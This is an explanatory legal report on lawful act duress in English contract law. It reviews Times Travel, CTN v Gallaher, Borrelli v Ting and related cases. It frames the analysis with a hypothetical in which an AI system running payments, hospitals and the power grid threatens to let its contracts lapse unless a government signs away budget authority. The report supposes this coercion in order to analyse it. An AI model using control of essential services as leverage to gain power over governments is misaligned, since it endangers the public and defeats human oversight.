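# Lawful act duress and AI systems that threaten to withhold essential services

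## What is lawful act duress?

In the contract law of England and Wales, duress is illegitimate pressure that causes someone to enter a contract, and the person pressured may have that contract set aside. The familiar example is a threat of violence. Lawful act duress is a rarer and more disputed kind, in which someone threatens to do something they are legally free to do, such as stop dealing with a customer or report a real crime to the police. English judges accept that a lawful threat can amount to duress, but only in narrow circumstances. The leading case is *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), known as *Times Travel*, in which the UK Supreme Court decided a dispute between an airline and a travel agent.

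Judges developed the doctrine in disputes over ships, debts and forged signatures. It matters for AI because whoever runs an essential service can threaten to stop providing it, and that threat may be lawful. An AI system, or the company that owns it, could use the threat to bargain for control over something much larger than the service. Whether the other side could later escape the bargain would depend on rules made for those very different disputes.

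Most threats of lawful action are harmless, and people could not negotiate without them. *Contracting Under Lawful Act Duress* (Tamblyn, 2010) starts from the general rule that people may threaten to do anything they may lawfully do. A seller who says "this is my last offer" is threatening to walk away. If the law forbade that threat, the seller could still walk away but could not warn the buyer first. Lawful act duress is an exception to this rule, and it is hard to say where the exception begins.

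### Voidable, not void

Duress makes a contract voidable, which means that the contract is valid until the wronged party chooses to have it set aside, a remedy that lawyers call rescission. A void contract, by contrast, never had any legal effect. In *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023), the majority of the UK Supreme Court stated that the wronged party may set the contract aside if the pressure was illegitimate and had a sufficient causal connection with the decision to sign.

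A person who signs under duress does, in a sense, agree. Someone who hears "your money or your life" understands the choice. Garske (2026), in *The Test for Lawful but Illegitimate Pressure*, quotes an Australian judge's remark that the victim "knows only too well" what is happening, and submits anyway. In *Pao On and others v Lau Yiu Long and another* (1979), the Privy Council, sitting as the final court of appeal for Hong Kong, instead called duress "a coercion of the will so as to vitiate consent". Garske objects that this older theory hides the victim's conscious choice. It also fits badly with the remedy. A contract made without any real consent ought to be void, yet the Privy Council held in the same judgment that duress only makes a contract voidable.

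The victim can therefore choose whether to set the contract aside, and may prefer to keep a bargain that has turned out well. A victim who waits too long after the pressure lifts, or who treats the contract as binding, can lose the right to set it aside. Lord Hodge, who wrote for the majority of the UK Supreme Court in *Times Travel*, described an Ontario case of this sort, *Stott v Merit*. A manager at an investment firm gave an employee, without warning, a contract that required him to pay off a client's debt to the firm. The employee had no chance to consult a lawyer and had good reason to fear for his job. The Ontario judges would have given him a remedy for economic duress if he had not later acted as though the contract bound him.

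### The three elements

Economic duress is duress by threats to a party's financial or business interests. In *Times Travel*, Lord Burrows, with whom the other four judges agreed on this point, said that a person seeking to escape a contract on this ground must establish that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused them to enter the contract, and that they had no reasonable alternative to giving in.

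The pressure need not be the only reason for signing. In *The Evia Luck*, a House of Lords case, Lord Goff required it to be "a significant cause". Causation is easier to establish for victims of violent threats, because the party relying on the contract must prove that the threats did not contribute to the decision at all, as the UK Supreme Court held in the Ukraine case. The requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative also seems to apply only to economic duress.

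*Pao On* is an example of a duress claim that failed. The Pao family had agreed to sell a property company to Fu Chip, a newly listed investment company, in exchange for Fu Chip shares. They had also promised to keep 60 per cent of those shares for a year. Then they refused to complete the sale unless Fu Chip's main shareholder, Lau Yiu Long, and his brother guaranteed that the retained shares would be worth HK$2.50 each at the end of that year. Fu Chip could have sued, and Lau knew that the Paos had no defence, but he feared that delay would shake public confidence in the company. He took legal advice, judged the risk of a fall in the shares to be small, and signed. The market then slumped, the shares dropped to 36 cents, and the brothers pleaded duress.

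The Privy Council rejected the plea of duress, finding commercial pressure but no coercion. It told judges to ask whether the person claiming duress protested, had another course open such as an adequate legal remedy, took independent advice, and tried to get out of the contract afterwards. The plea failed even though the Paos had threatened to break a contract, which is an unlawful act.

Such pleas continue to fail. 4 Stone Buildings' *Circuit Commercial Court decision on economic duress* (2026), a note from a barristers' chambers, describes a recent case in which a lender sued to recover money it had advanced to support the purchase of a German steelworks. The defendant argued that the loan agreement had been procured by economic duress, but the court rejected that defence and upheld the claim in full.

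### From threats of violence to threats to business

For a long time, English judges treated duress mainly as a matter of physical threats. In *Pao On*, the Privy Council doubted whether, at common law, anything but duress of the person (threats to someone's life, body or liberty) had been enough to make a contract voidable. Threats to property had a weaker effect. After *Astley v Reynolds* (1731), a person could recover money paid under economic compulsion, but under the rule in *Skeate v Beale* (1841), a threat to goods was not a ground for undoing a contract. Someone who paid cash to get goods back was therefore better placed than someone who signed a promise to pay. This distinction is hard to defend, but it survived into the 1970s.

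Judges then quickly moved away from the view that only threats of injury could amount to duress. In 1973 Lord Wilberforce and Lord Simon, in *Barton v Armstrong*, a Privy Council appeal about threats of violence, described duress in terms that were not confined to such threats. They wrote that people consent for many reasons, including advice, persuasion and commercial pressure, and that the law has picked out some that it "will not accept as a reason for voluntary action". Two High Court judges, Kerr in 1976 and Mocatta in 1978, accepted in shipping cases that commercial pressure could make a contract voidable. In *Pao On* the Privy Council saw nothing contrary to principle in the idea, provided that the pressure amounted to coercion of the will.

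The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, recognised economic duress in *Universe Tankships Inc. of Monrovia v International Transport Workers Federation* (1982). The case is usually called *The Universe Sentinel*, after the ship that a union's boycott had kept in port, and is often dated to 1983, the year of the law report. The judges did not have to decide what duress requires because, as Tamblyn points out, both sides accepted that there was duress if the union had acted unlawfully and none if a statute protected it. Lord Diplock and Lord Scarman discussed the question anyway, and later courts have built on what they wrote.

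### Why "illegitimate" and not "unlawful"

Lord Diplock explained duress as apparent consent that one party obtains by pressure "which the law does not regard as legitimate". He could have written "unlawful", since the case was about unlawful threats. Lord Goff also used "illegitimate" in *The Evia Luck*, another dispute between a shipowner and a union. "Illegitimate" is wider than "unlawful" because it covers any pressure the law will not accept as a reason for agreeing, whether or not the threatened act is unlawful.

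Lord Burrows gave this choice of word as the first of three reasons for holding that lawful act duress exists. By itself it is weak support, since neither decision depended on a lawful threat. His other two reasons are stronger. The crime of blackmail covers threats to do lawful things, and since 1866 English courts had been releasing people from promises made to save a relative from prosecution.

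Because a lawful threat can amount to duress, a judge can tell very little from the threat alone. In *Thorne v Motor Trade Association* (1937), Lord Wright described it as perfectly proper for an employee to threaten to look for another job unless wages go up, or for a landowner to agree not to build if the neighbour pays. Lord Atkin observed in the same case that even a blackmailer usually threatens something he has every right to do, and that he has to justify the demand. Lord Scarman applied the point to contracts in *The Universe Sentinel*. A threat of unlawful action is illegitimate whatever the demand, but whether a threat of lawful action is illegitimate depends on what the threatening party wants in return.

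Tamblyn recounts a 2003 Privy Council case about a special forces soldier who had to sign a confidentiality agreement or go back to his original regiment, with less pay and a loss of reputation. The army was entitled to send him back. Lord Hoffmann accepted that a threat to do something lawful might amount to duress, but he thought the demand for confidentiality was reasonable, and the agreement stood.

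Judges look mainly at the demand, but Lord Hodge said in *Times Travel* that they also consider how the threatening party behaved, including the nature of the pressure, and the circumstances of the party under threat. An older gambling case, *Norreys v Zeffert* (1939), suggests why the threat matters even when the demand is the same. A creditor wanted a gambler to pay a betting debt. The judge found that the two had never reached an agreement, but he went on to consider which threats could have supported one. The creditor could properly have bargained with a threat to report the debt to the racing authorities, because that was a recognised way of protecting his business interests, but not with a threat to tell the gambler's social club.

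### Birks's difficulty

In 1989 the legal scholar Peter Birks described a drawback of letting lawful threats count as duress. If only unlawful threats count, a judge can ask whether the threatened act breaks a legal rule. Once lawful threats count too, the judge has only social morality to separate acceptable pressure from unacceptable pressure. Judges become, in his words, "the arbiters of social evaluation". This matters to businesses because almost every contract involves some pressure, and a firm that drives a hard bargain wants to know when it signs whether the contract will be enforceable.

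Some lawyers think this is reason enough to abandon the doctrine. The Court of Appeal of New South Wales rejected it in 2005 and limited duress to unlawful conduct. In 2020, Paul Davies and William Day urged the UK Supreme Court to abolish it, arguing that this would leave no gap in the law because so few reported cases had applied it.

Part of the argument is that two other doctrines already protect people who deserve protection. Undue influence applies where one party takes unfair advantage of its influence over another, typically in a relationship of trust, so that the weaker party does not decide independently. An unconscionable bargain is an oppressive deal that one party obtains by exploiting, in a morally culpable way, another's serious disadvantage, such as poverty, ignorance or lack of advice. Garske replies that neither doctrine protects the ordinary victim of a lawful threat, because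 both require some impairment of the weaker party's judgement and a victim of duress may be thinking clearly.

That answer seems right. Garske's answer to the complaint about uncertainty is less convincing. It is that lawful act duress would be no vaguer than the other two doctrines. But those doctrines concern people in some special position of weakness, while lawful act duress could in principle cover anyone who has signed a contract reluctantly, and a vague rule does more damage when it applies to so many deals.

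Birks acknowledged the difficulty but thought that lawful threats should sometimes count as duress, and Lord Burrows agreed. Otherwise, a person who finds a technically lawful way to compel others keeps the proceeds until the legislature bans it. The UK Supreme Court kept the doctrine. Lord Hodge wrote that its boundaries are not fixed, and that courts should be cautious about extending them, particularly in negotiations between businesses.

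### The test case

The rest of this report uses a hypothetical test case. An AI system runs a country's payments, schedules its hospitals' work and balances its electricity grid by matching supply to demand from moment to moment. It works under contracts that either side may end on three months' notice. No law requires anyone to renew them.

The government then learns that it can renew the contracts only if it signs away binding authority over its budget. If it refuses, the contracts will end and the service will stop. No replacement can be ready in time.

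## When have English courts undone a deal because of a lawful threat?

None of the English cases closely resembles that bargain. In the UK Supreme Court, Lord Hodge found five cases, spread over a century and a half, in which courts had undone a deal because of a lawful threat. Three concern crimes within a family, one an insolvent electronics group, and one a cargo of scrap metal. He wanted courts to be cautious about going any further, so the details of what the defendants did in these five cases matter.

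### Threats to prosecute a relative

In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son forged his father's signature on promissory notes for large sums. When a bank found out, its representatives pressed the father to take on the debt. They told him they could not agree to stifle a prosecution, and that a conviction would mean transportation for life. The father understood the implied threat, promised to pay and mortgaged his property as security. The House of Lords held the contract invalid on two separate grounds: it was an illegal agreement to stifle a prosecution, and the bank had obtained it by undue influence.

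With two grounds, it is hard to tell whether the threat alone would have been enough. The Court of Appeal's *Kaufman v. Gerson* (1904) is clearer, because the parties made their contract in France, where such an agreement was lawful. Kaufman had given Gerson money to buy animal skins, which they would sell for their joint benefit, and Gerson kept some of the money. Kaufman threatened to prosecute him. To prevent this and protect her children's name, Gerson's wife agreed in writing to repay the missing money from her own property. She paid about £800 in instalments over several years, and Kaufman then sued her in England for the rest.

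The trial judge ruled for Kaufman. He accepted that English law would not enforce an English contract obtained in this way, but he thought a French one should stand unless the pressure was something like torture or drugging. Collins, the senior judge on appeal, disagreed. He said that the form of coercion did not matter if the wife's will had given way, and that some people yield more easily to moral pressure than to a threat of violence. All three appeal judges refused to enforce the contract, and they relied on the coercion alone.

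Kaufman had lost the money, and his lawyers suggested that French law would have let him recover it from the wife's property through a civil claim. Collins answered that Kaufman had not been content with that remedy and had used the threat to get something more. A creditor with a genuine grievance, and perhaps a valid claim, can still lose a contract because of how he obtained it.

The last of the three cases, *Mutual Finance Ltd v John Wetton and Sons Ltd* (1937), involved the least explicit threat. Joseph Wetton had obtained a lorry on hire purchase by forging signatures on a guarantee from the family company, and the finance company wanted a genuine one. Its representative knew that Joseph's brother Percy feared a prosecution would kill their seriously ill father, and kept stressing how serious the matter was for Joseph. Percy signed for the family company. Porter J set the guarantee aside,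 holding it was enough that the family gave it to prevent a prosecution and that the finance company knew and intended this. He did not require a direct threat or a promise not to prosecute.

Anyone who discovers a forgery may report it to the police. These creditors used that freedom to get money or security from relatives who had taken no part in the crime. Lord Hodge described the wrong as using knowledge of a crime to obtain a personal benefit.

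### Why these became duress cases

None of the three decisions rests on duress in the modern sense. English law once had two separate sets of courts, which developed different grounds for undoing a contract. The common law courts developed duress, while the Chancery courts, which applied the more flexible rules known as equity, developed undue influence. In 1937 Porter J still believed that duress required unlawful force or a threat of it, so he relied on undue influence.

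Undue influence never suited these cases well, because it usually arises from a relationship of trust. The bank in *Williams v Bayley* had no such relationship with the father and relied only on its threat. Lord Burrows explained in the UK Supreme Court that once judges had accepted economic duress in the 1970s, they had no reason to keep treating these cases as undue influence. He classed them as duress, but not economic duress, because the creditors had threatened the families' reputations and feelings rather than their businesses.

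Tamblyn was more sceptical in 2010, noting that the prosecution cases were at most consistent with a doctrine of lawful act duress, because the judges had not reasoned in those terms. He was right about the original reasoning, but later judges have read the cases differently. Lord Justice Steyn in 1994 and Mr Justice Cooke in 2012 both cited the Wetton case as an example of an illegitimate threat.

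The reclassification also brought equity's standards into the law of duress. Lord Hodge relied on the old cases for the idea that a defendant's behaviour must be unconscionable, meaning so morally reprehensible that a court will not let the defendant rely on the contract. Garske defends the same standard, partly because it lets courts consider how the threatening party behaved before making the threat. That earlier behaviour decided both business cases.

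### Ting and the rescue scheme

Lord Burrows listed seven cases since English courts recognised economic duress in which judges had accepted that a lawful economic threat could be grounds for undoing a deal or a payment. The plea of lawful act duress was decisive in only two of them. In both, the defendant deliberately put the other party in a weak position before making the demand, a tactic Lord Hodge called manoeuvring.

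*Cosimo Borelli (as liquidator of AKAI Holdings Limited) and others v James* (2010), known as *Borrelli v Ting*, was a Privy Council appeal from Bermuda about the collapse of Akai Holdings. Akai controlled an electronics group with reported assets of more than US$2 billion in January 1999. By the end of that year it had failed, with debts exceeding its assets by an estimated US$1 billion. Its liquidators, who had to recover what they could for the creditors, had very little money, and three years of the company's books were missing. James Ting, the former chairman and chief executive, had a legal duty to help them but avoided doing so.

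The liquidators found a way to raise about HK$46.6 million by transferring Akai's shares, and with them its stock exchange listing, to another company. The scheme needed the support of three quarters of the shares voted, by value. Ting controlled two companies with 5.2 per cent of the shares, enough to defeat the scheme at the meeting in November 2002. When the chairman of the meeting rejected the two companies' paperwork, Ting, who was in Shanghai, arranged for someone in Hong Kong to type backdated board resolutions and forge his signature on them.

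The liquidators asked a Bermuda court to disallow the votes. The buyer could withdraw after 31 December. Ting had his messenger swear falsely that the resolutions were genuine. One judge stepped down after Ting's side objected to him, the next broke her arm, and a third stepped down after further objections. On 30 December, with no hope of a ruling in time, the liquidators settled. Ting's companies withdrew their opposition, and the liquidators promised never to sue him and to stop investigating possible claims against him.

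The scheme went through the next day. In 2005 the liquidators gained access to material that the Hong Kong police had seized, and concluded that Ting had taken large sums from Akai. When they sued him in Hong Kong, he asked the Bermuda courts to hold them to their promise.

The Privy Council released the liquidators from their agreement with Ting. He "had the Liquidators over a barrel" because he had withheld his help, opposed the scheme solely to deprive the investigation of funds, and used forgery and false evidence. In return for their promise, he had given them only what he should have given them from the start.

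Ting also argued that it was too late to unwind the settlement, because nobody could now reverse the scheme. The judges replied that setting the settlement aside would put everyone where they would have been if he had not used illegitimate means. He then argued that the settlement was so broadly worded that the liquidators had signed away any right to withdraw. The judges rejected this because it would let a person use illegitimate pressure to obtain a contract that the victim could never escape, just by drafting it widely enough.

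Ting's blocking vote alone would not have been enough to undo the deal. The UK Supreme Court compared his case with a New Zealand one, *Dold v Murphy* (2020). Murphy owned 6.2 per cent of a tourism company that had received an unexpectedly high offer of 112 million Australian dollars, and he refused to sell unless the other two owners each paid him an extra 2 million. They paid, and Dold, one of the two, later tried to recover his share on the ground of duress. He failed because Murphy, though opportunistic, had done nothing unlawful and was entitled to look after his own interests.

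It is also not enough to take advantage of someone who is already in trouble. Tamblyn describes *Alf Vaughan v Royscot* (1999), in which receivers were trying to sell a failed company's business as a going concern. They needed vehicles that the company held on hire purchase and still owed £34,000 on. The finance company had the right to take the vehicles back, and it demanded £82,000 to leave them. The receivers paid and then failed to recover the difference. The finance company had driven a very hard bargain, but it had not caused the insolvency that allowed it to do so.

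### The Cenk Kaptanoglu

The other successful business case, *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* (2012), arose from events that took less than a month. Mondaq's *Progress Bulk Carriers Limited v. Tube City IMS LLC (Cenk K)*, a legal commentary, gives the dates. On 2 April 2009 the owners of a ship agreed to carry shredded scrap from the United States to China. On 7 April they hired the ship out to someone else without telling the charterers, the company that had booked it first. The charterers found out on 16 April. Two days later the owners promised to find another ship and pay for the loss they had caused.

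The charterers relied on this promise and did not look for another ship themselves. The owners eventually offered the *Agia*, which would load late, and the charterers' customers in China would accept a late cargo only at a lower price. On 28 April the owners made a "take it or leave it" offer. The charterers could have the *Agia* with $2 a tonne off the freight, far less than they stood to lose on the sale, but only if they gave up their claims for damages over the late ship. They accepted under protest, because by then they had no other practical way to deliver the scrap.

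Arbitrators held that the charterers could set the waiver aside, and in the High Court Cooke J rejected the owners' appeal. The owners argued that they had been under no obligation to supply the *Agia* and had simply taken advantage of the market. Cooke J answered that the owners' breach of contract was the root cause of the charterers' difficulty, and that their misleading conduct afterwards had left the charterers with no real choice. This reasoning would not have applied if the owners had refused the *Agia* to a stranger who urgently needed a ship.

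Like Akai's liquidators, the charterers signed away a legal claim against the party threatening them. Lord Hodge put more weight on the reprehensible way the defendants had cornered their victims, and Lord Burrows on the dishonesty of asking for the waiver. The supplier in the test case has so far done neither. It is relying on notice terms both sides agreed, and is not trying to get rid of a claim against it.

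### Were these really lawful threats?

Ting had forged documents and the shipowners had broken a contract, so neither case may belong under lawful act duress. Nigel Jones, the airline's barrister in *Times Travel*, argued that both were really cases of unlawful acts. If so, English law would have no example of a business escaping a contract because of a lawful threat. Jones also wanted the court to hold that lawful act duress exists only where someone has committed the crime of blackmail.

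Lord Burrows saw some attraction in this but rejected it. He thought the argument about blackmail was circular. Jones wanted to treat blackmail as a kind of unlawful means, but whether a threat of lawful action is blackmail depends largely on whether the demand is warranted. A judge who used the crime to identify unlawful pressure would be assuming an answer to much the same question that the court has to decide in a duress case.

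He replied that, in the two business cases, a court should look at the pressure that finally produced the agreement. He thought Ting was lawfully free to keep delaying the scheme through his minority shareholding. The shipowners had no binding obligation to supply the *Agia*, so they broke no contract by threatening to withhold it. Their earlier breach had given them the chance to apply pressure, but the lawful threat made the charterers sign.

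This works reasonably well for the ship, although even there the legal scholar Lee says in *Compromise and Coercion* only that the duress was founded "(in part)" on a lawful threat. Cooke J thought it would be odd if a threatened breach of contract could count as illegitimate pressure but a past breach, followed by conduct that exploited it, could not. His reasoning makes the earlier breach part of the pressure.

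The reply is weaker for Ting. Lord Burrows said Ting had used forgery and false evidence "initially", before the lawful delay that led to the settlement. But according to the Privy Council, the false affidavit came after the shareholders' meeting, when the liquidators were already running out of time. The Privy Council also noted that nobody had suggested a court would have let the votes stand. A shareholder who blocks a scheme with votes that a court would disallow, and defends them with false evidence, is not obviously exercising a lawful freedom.

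Whichever label is right, both defendants had broken a legal duty before they made their demands, so neither case is an example of a court releasing a business from a contract when the other side had acted lawfully throughout. The family cases come closer, leaving aside the possibility that the creditors were guilty of blackmail, but they depended on the fear that a son, husband or brother would be prosecuted.

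### Attempts since 2021

Lawyers advising businesses have read *Times Travel* as requiring something more than a lawful threat and a dishonest demand. A&O Shearman's *hardnosed commercial negotiation that exploits monopoly advantage not duress* gives a breach of duty and a misleading act as examples of what the majority meant. The same note reports that a court later applied the decision to a quite different kind of threat in *Heritage Travel v Windhorst*. The court assumed that Heritage had told Windhorst it was prepared to disclose matters to potential investors unless he agreed to terms that later became part of a settlement.

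*Al Saif Group v Cable*, which JD Supra describes, was closer to the old prosecution cases. Al Saif had lost about £4 million on contracts connected with an alleged scam, and Cable signed a settlement deed agreeing to cover the losses. He later said he had signed under duress. The judge found that only one of the alleged threats was proved, a threat to bring criminal proceedings against him.

Cable's plea failed even though his case looks much like *Williams v Bayley* and Lord Hodge's account of the prosecution cases extends to threats to report the victim's own crimes. One difference is that the creditors in the older cases made a father, a wife and a brother answer for someone else's wrong, while Al Saif sought to recover its losses from the man it accused of causing them.

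## What happened when a sole supplier threatened to stop supplying?

In the two English cases closest to the test case, a business depended on a supplier with no real competitor. The supplier threatened to do something it was legally free to do, such as not renew a contract, and the business gave up money to prevent it. Neither case involved forgery or a threat of prosecution. Both businesses later asked the courts to undo what they had done, and both lost on appeal. In the second case, *Times Travel*, the judges agreed on the result but disagreed about whether a supplier that knew it was in the wrong would also have won.

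### The stolen cigarettes

C.T.N. Cash and Carry (CTN) ran warehouses in six Lancashire towns and bought cigarettes from Gallaher, apparently the only distributor in England of brands such as Silk Cut and Benson & Hedges. Every order was a separate contract. Gallaher never had to accept the next one, and it could withdraw CTN's credit at any time.

The dispute in *C.T.N. Cash and Carry Ltd v Gallaher Ltd*, decided by the Court of Appeal in 1993 but often dated 1994, when it was reported, began with a delivery to the wrong warehouse. In November 1986 the manager of CTN's Preston warehouse ordered cigarettes worth about £17,000. A Gallaher employee wrote the address of CTN's Burnley warehouse on the delivery note, and the driver took the cigarettes there. Staff at Burnley soon noticed, and Gallaher agreed to move the cigarettes to Preston on 28 November, but robbers stole all of them the day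 before. Gallaher sent a new consignment to Preston, which CTN paid for, and then invoiced CTN for the stolen cigarettes as well.

CTN did not owe this money, but the trial judge found that Gallaher honestly believed the loss fell on CTN, and nobody challenged that finding. CTN rejected the invoice, and the argument lasted about two years. Then a Gallaher representative told CTN's finance director that there would be no more credit unless CTN paid. CTN paid because it saw this as the lesser of two evils. It sued to get the money back in September 1989, though the two companies kept trading until January 1991.

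CTN's barrister, Hilary Heilbron, argued that Gallaher had used the threat to extort money it had no right to. She said the threat was powerful because losing credit would have seriously endangered CTN's business. Lord Justice Steyn, whose leading judgment the UK Supreme Court later quoted at length, rejected the claim because of three features of the case taken together.

Steyn relied on three features of the case in rejecting duress. The first was that two trading companies were dealing with each other at arm's length. Gallaher was in a sense a monopolist, but Steyn said that the control of monopolies was a matter for Parliament and that a monopoly could not by itself turn ordinary pressure into duress. The second was that Gallaher could refuse to sell to CTN in future for any reason or for none, so it was plainly also free to keep selling without giving credit. The last, which he called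 "critically important", was that Gallaher honestly believed CTN owed it the money it was pressing for.

Steyn thought a ruling for CTN would be a radical step that would make commercial bargaining less certain. Businesses that later fell out could reopen accounts they had settled in good faith. He wanted commercial law to encourage fair dealing, but he thought it a mistake for the law to aim too high when the judge would have to ask whether conduct was morally or socially unacceptable, and not just whether it was lawful.

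He said lawful act duress might be relatively rare between businesses and especially hard to establish against someone who honestly believed their demand was valid, but he would "deliberately refrain from saying 'never'".

Sir Donald Nicholls agreed with the result but was uneasy about it, because by the time of the appeal Gallaher knew it had been wrong about the stolen cigarettes and still would not return the money. He wondered whether CTN might have had a claim in unjust enrichment, the area of law that makes people give back benefits they have no right to keep. CTN had not argued this, and had accepted that its claim would fail if it could not establish duress.

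The judgment leaves an obvious question. If Gallaher's honesty was critically important, a dishonest Gallaher might have lost, but Steyn did not say so.

### A wheat board and a shareholder who wanted more

About seventy years earlier, in *Smith v William Charlick Limited* (1924), the High Court of Australia dealt with a supplier that had a monopoly by statute and admitted it was not owed the money. During the First World War, South Australia set up a scheme under which a Wheat Harvest Board sold the growers' wheat, and from 1917 millers in the state could buy from nobody else. The Board delivered wheat to William Charlick Limited, a milling company, which paid the agreed prices of 5s. and 6s. 6d. a bushel.

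At the end of January 1920 the Board raised its price to 7s. 8d. It then demanded the difference, more than £3,500 in total, on wheat and flour that Charlick still had in stock. Charlick could not mill without the Board's wheat, and in a letter dated 27 March the Board said it would do no further business with the company unless it received payment by noon on the 29th.

When the mill owners sent a deputation to protest, the Board's manager told them that the Board claimed a moral right to the surcharge but not a legal one. The Board reasoned that millers could now charge more for flour because the price of wheat had risen, so the growers deserved the extra money. Charlick paid £1,952 under protest and sued for its return.

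The trial judge ordered repayment. He thought a payment was involuntary if the payer did not owe the money and paid only to avert a great evil that both sides knew would follow a refusal. Four of the five High Court judges reversed his decision. Chief Justice Knox said that the Board had not threatened to interfere with any of Charlick's legal rights. The company had paid to persuade it to do something that the Board had no legal duty to do.

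Isaacs J worried that the trial judge's rule would also cover cases such as a bank refusing to raise a customer's credit limit or a wholesaler refusing to supply a shop. He wrote that "[r]efusal to relieve from business difficulties is not the creation of those difficulties."

Higgins J dissented, but he did not think Charlick's desperate need was enough to let it recover the payment. He imagined someone who owns a strip of land one foot wide that a neighbour must cross to reach the public road. The owner can demand an extortionate price, and the neighbour cannot recover it. Higgins thought the Board was different because it had only the powers that statute gave it, and those did not include refusing further supplies to a buyer who would not pay extra for wheat it had already bought.

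The Board did not pretend to be collecting a debt, so Charlick knew that it was paying for the chance of future business. The case therefore does not settle what should happen to a supplier that demands payment of a debt it knows is not owed.

The New Zealand case *Dold v Murphy* concerned Murphy's refusal to sell his 6.2 per cent of a tourism company, but the court took a similar approach. According to nzbloglex's *Economic Duress* (2020), his fellow investors complained that he had held a pistol to their heads. The judges said that refusals to deal are a matter for competition statutes, which address misuse of market power that harms consumers, and not for private contract disputes. They also thought it didn't matter whether Murphy honestly believed he was entitled to more.

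Lord Burrows noted in *Times Travel* that Dold could have chosen not to sell. Dold would have lost a very good price but kept his share of the company. Charlick had no comparable option, and neither does the government in the test case.

### How the airline got its waiver

Times Travel was a small family business that sold tickets to Pakistan. *Economic duress* (Cary, 2019) reports that its customers came almost entirely from the Pakistani community in and around Birmingham. Pakistan International Airlines was the only airline that flew directly from the UK to Pakistan, and it could end Times Travel's agency at the end of any month with at least a month's notice. Times Travel's barrister, Nigel Jones, later conceded that the contract was one-sided and that the company had built its business on a single airline without legal safeguards.

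At first the airline paid the agency 9 per cent commission on tickets, plus an additional commission. It stopped the additional commission in 2008. In October 2010 it tried to replace the 9 per cent commission with an arrangement under which agents bought tickets at 7 per cent below the airline's own price and made their money from what they charged customers. Agents objected. The High Court's *Nottingham Travel (UK) Limited v Pakistan International Airlines Corporation* (2025), a later case about the same dispute, records that one agent sued in February 2011 and another thirty in October 2012.

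The airline pressured Times Travel not to join them. Early in September 2012 it showed a draft of a new contract to Asrar Ahmad, one of the agency's two directors. He asked to take a copy away so that he could read it carefully, get legal advice and discuss it with his son, the other director. The airline refused.

On 14 September the airline gave all its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October, and offered them new terms. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation of tickets from 300 to 60. The trial judge found that the agency would have gone out of business if the cut had lasted much longer. On 24 September the airline told Times Travel to take the new contract or leave it. Times Travel signed, which meant it would get its old allocation back.

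Nobody disputed that the airline was within its rights both in giving notice and in cutting the tickets.

In the new contract, Times Travel waived all its claims for commission under the earlier arrangements. The largest claim, for the 9 per cent commission, was worth £1.215 million before interest, though the agency would have had to deduct about £435,000 that it had already received. It also claimed the additional commission, perhaps £250,000 to £300,000, and £56,639 in commission on fuel surcharges.

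### Three courts, two results

Times Travel sued in December 2014 and won in the High Court in June 2017. Warren J held that the airline had owed the 9 per cent commission all along but had genuinely believed that it did not. He rejected the claim for additional commission. He thought the claim on fuel surcharges before October 2010 was so strong that a judge would have upheld it without a full trial.

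At trial, the airline's barrister accepted that the airline had given notice in order to make its agents lose their existing claims. Warren J said people might disagree about whether this showed bad faith. He found that Times Travel had not proved bad faith and the airline had not proved good faith, but he still held that there was duress.

A second agency, Nottingham Travel, signed a contract in the same form, with the same waiver of past claims, but lost its claim of duress. According to the High Court, the airline had also promised Nottingham Travel whatever terms the agents who were suing might obtain. Warren J thought this promise effectively removed the objectionable part of the new contract, so the waiver ended only the other agency's past claims.

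In May 2019 the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in favour of Times Travel. Edwards's *Lawful economic duress and reasonableness* explains that Lord Justice David Richards started from the principle that neither the common law nor equity allows a court to undo a contract because one side had more bargaining power or exploited a monopoly. He held that lawful pressure is not duress if the person applying it believes in good faith that they are entitled to what they demand, even if that belief is unreasonable. He reasoned that everyone could agree that bad faith was unacceptable and that it could be proved as a fact, whereas reasonableness was too uncertain a standard.

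He thought that Warren J should have stopped considering good and bad faith after accepting that Times Travel had not proved bad faith, a point the law firm Wiggin highlights in its note on the case. Lady Justice Asplin agreed with the result but, according to Gowling WLG, acknowledged that it might seem harsh, since the airline had left the agency no practical choice but to give up valid claims.

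The UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed Times Travel's appeal in August 2021. Lord Hodge wrote for four of the five judges. Lord Burrows reached the same result for different reasons.

### Lord Hodge's reasoning

Lord Hodge began with the five earlier cases in which the person pressured had succeeded. He thought they shared a standard, unconscionability, and that judges meant this when they called lawful pressure illegitimate. He described the standard as high.

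This could have left Lord Hodge with the difficulty that Birks had described, since judges may disagree about what behaviour is reprehensible. He accepted that judges should not apply the standard to every contract without regard to context. He said that courts of equity had identified specific situations in which they should help, such as the abuse of a relationship of trust. He noted that the Singapore Court of Appeal had refused in 2018 to adopt a single broad doctrine of unconscionability, because judges would have no workable criteria for applying it.

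To decide how the standard applies to commercial negotiations, Lord Hodge considered two doctrines that English law lacks. One concerns unequal bargaining power. People negotiate to get rights they do not yet have, and the stronger party can often insist on terms that an equal would refuse. A sole supplier may turn a customer away, or charge extra for agreeing to deal. English judges have long left it to Parliament to decide when to stop this, and Lord Hodge cited cases going back to 1855.

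The other is a general duty of good faith in contracting. English judges have dealt with particular kinds of unfairness as they arose, but have never required people to negotiate in good faith. Lord Hodge quoted the legal scholar Jack Beatson, who later became a judge, for the principle that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit. A person who may do something may generally do it for any reason or none. Beatson admitted that this leaves much objectionable conduct unchecked, but defended it because people know where they stand in a negotiation and because he thought judges should not usually decide what is socially unacceptable.

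Lord Hodge expected courts in Canada and the United States, which have general duties of good faith, to be more open to claims like Times Travel's. He did not think English judges could reach the same result through duress. If a monopolist's refusal to deal were illegitimate just because the customer could not survive it, the courts would in effect be applying a doctrine of unequal bargaining power.

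Duress therefore required something more. In Ting's case and *The Cenk Kaptanoglu*, this was the defendants' use of reprehensible means to put their victims in a weak position. Lord Hodge found nothing similar in *Times Travel*. The airline had given proper notice, reduced the ticket allocation as its contract allowed, and made a take-it-or-leave-it offer. This was a "hard-nosed exercise of monopoly power", which could not by itself be duress.

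When he went through the airline's conduct, he did not mention its refusal to let Ahmad take the draft away. This is surprising, because earlier in the judgment he had described a Canadian case in which the judges thought it important that a consultant could take a draft contract away and get legal advice. Refusing a small family firm that chance seems at least relevant to whether the pressure was reprehensible. The point may have played so little part because Times Travel had not produced evidence about whether it took independent advice.

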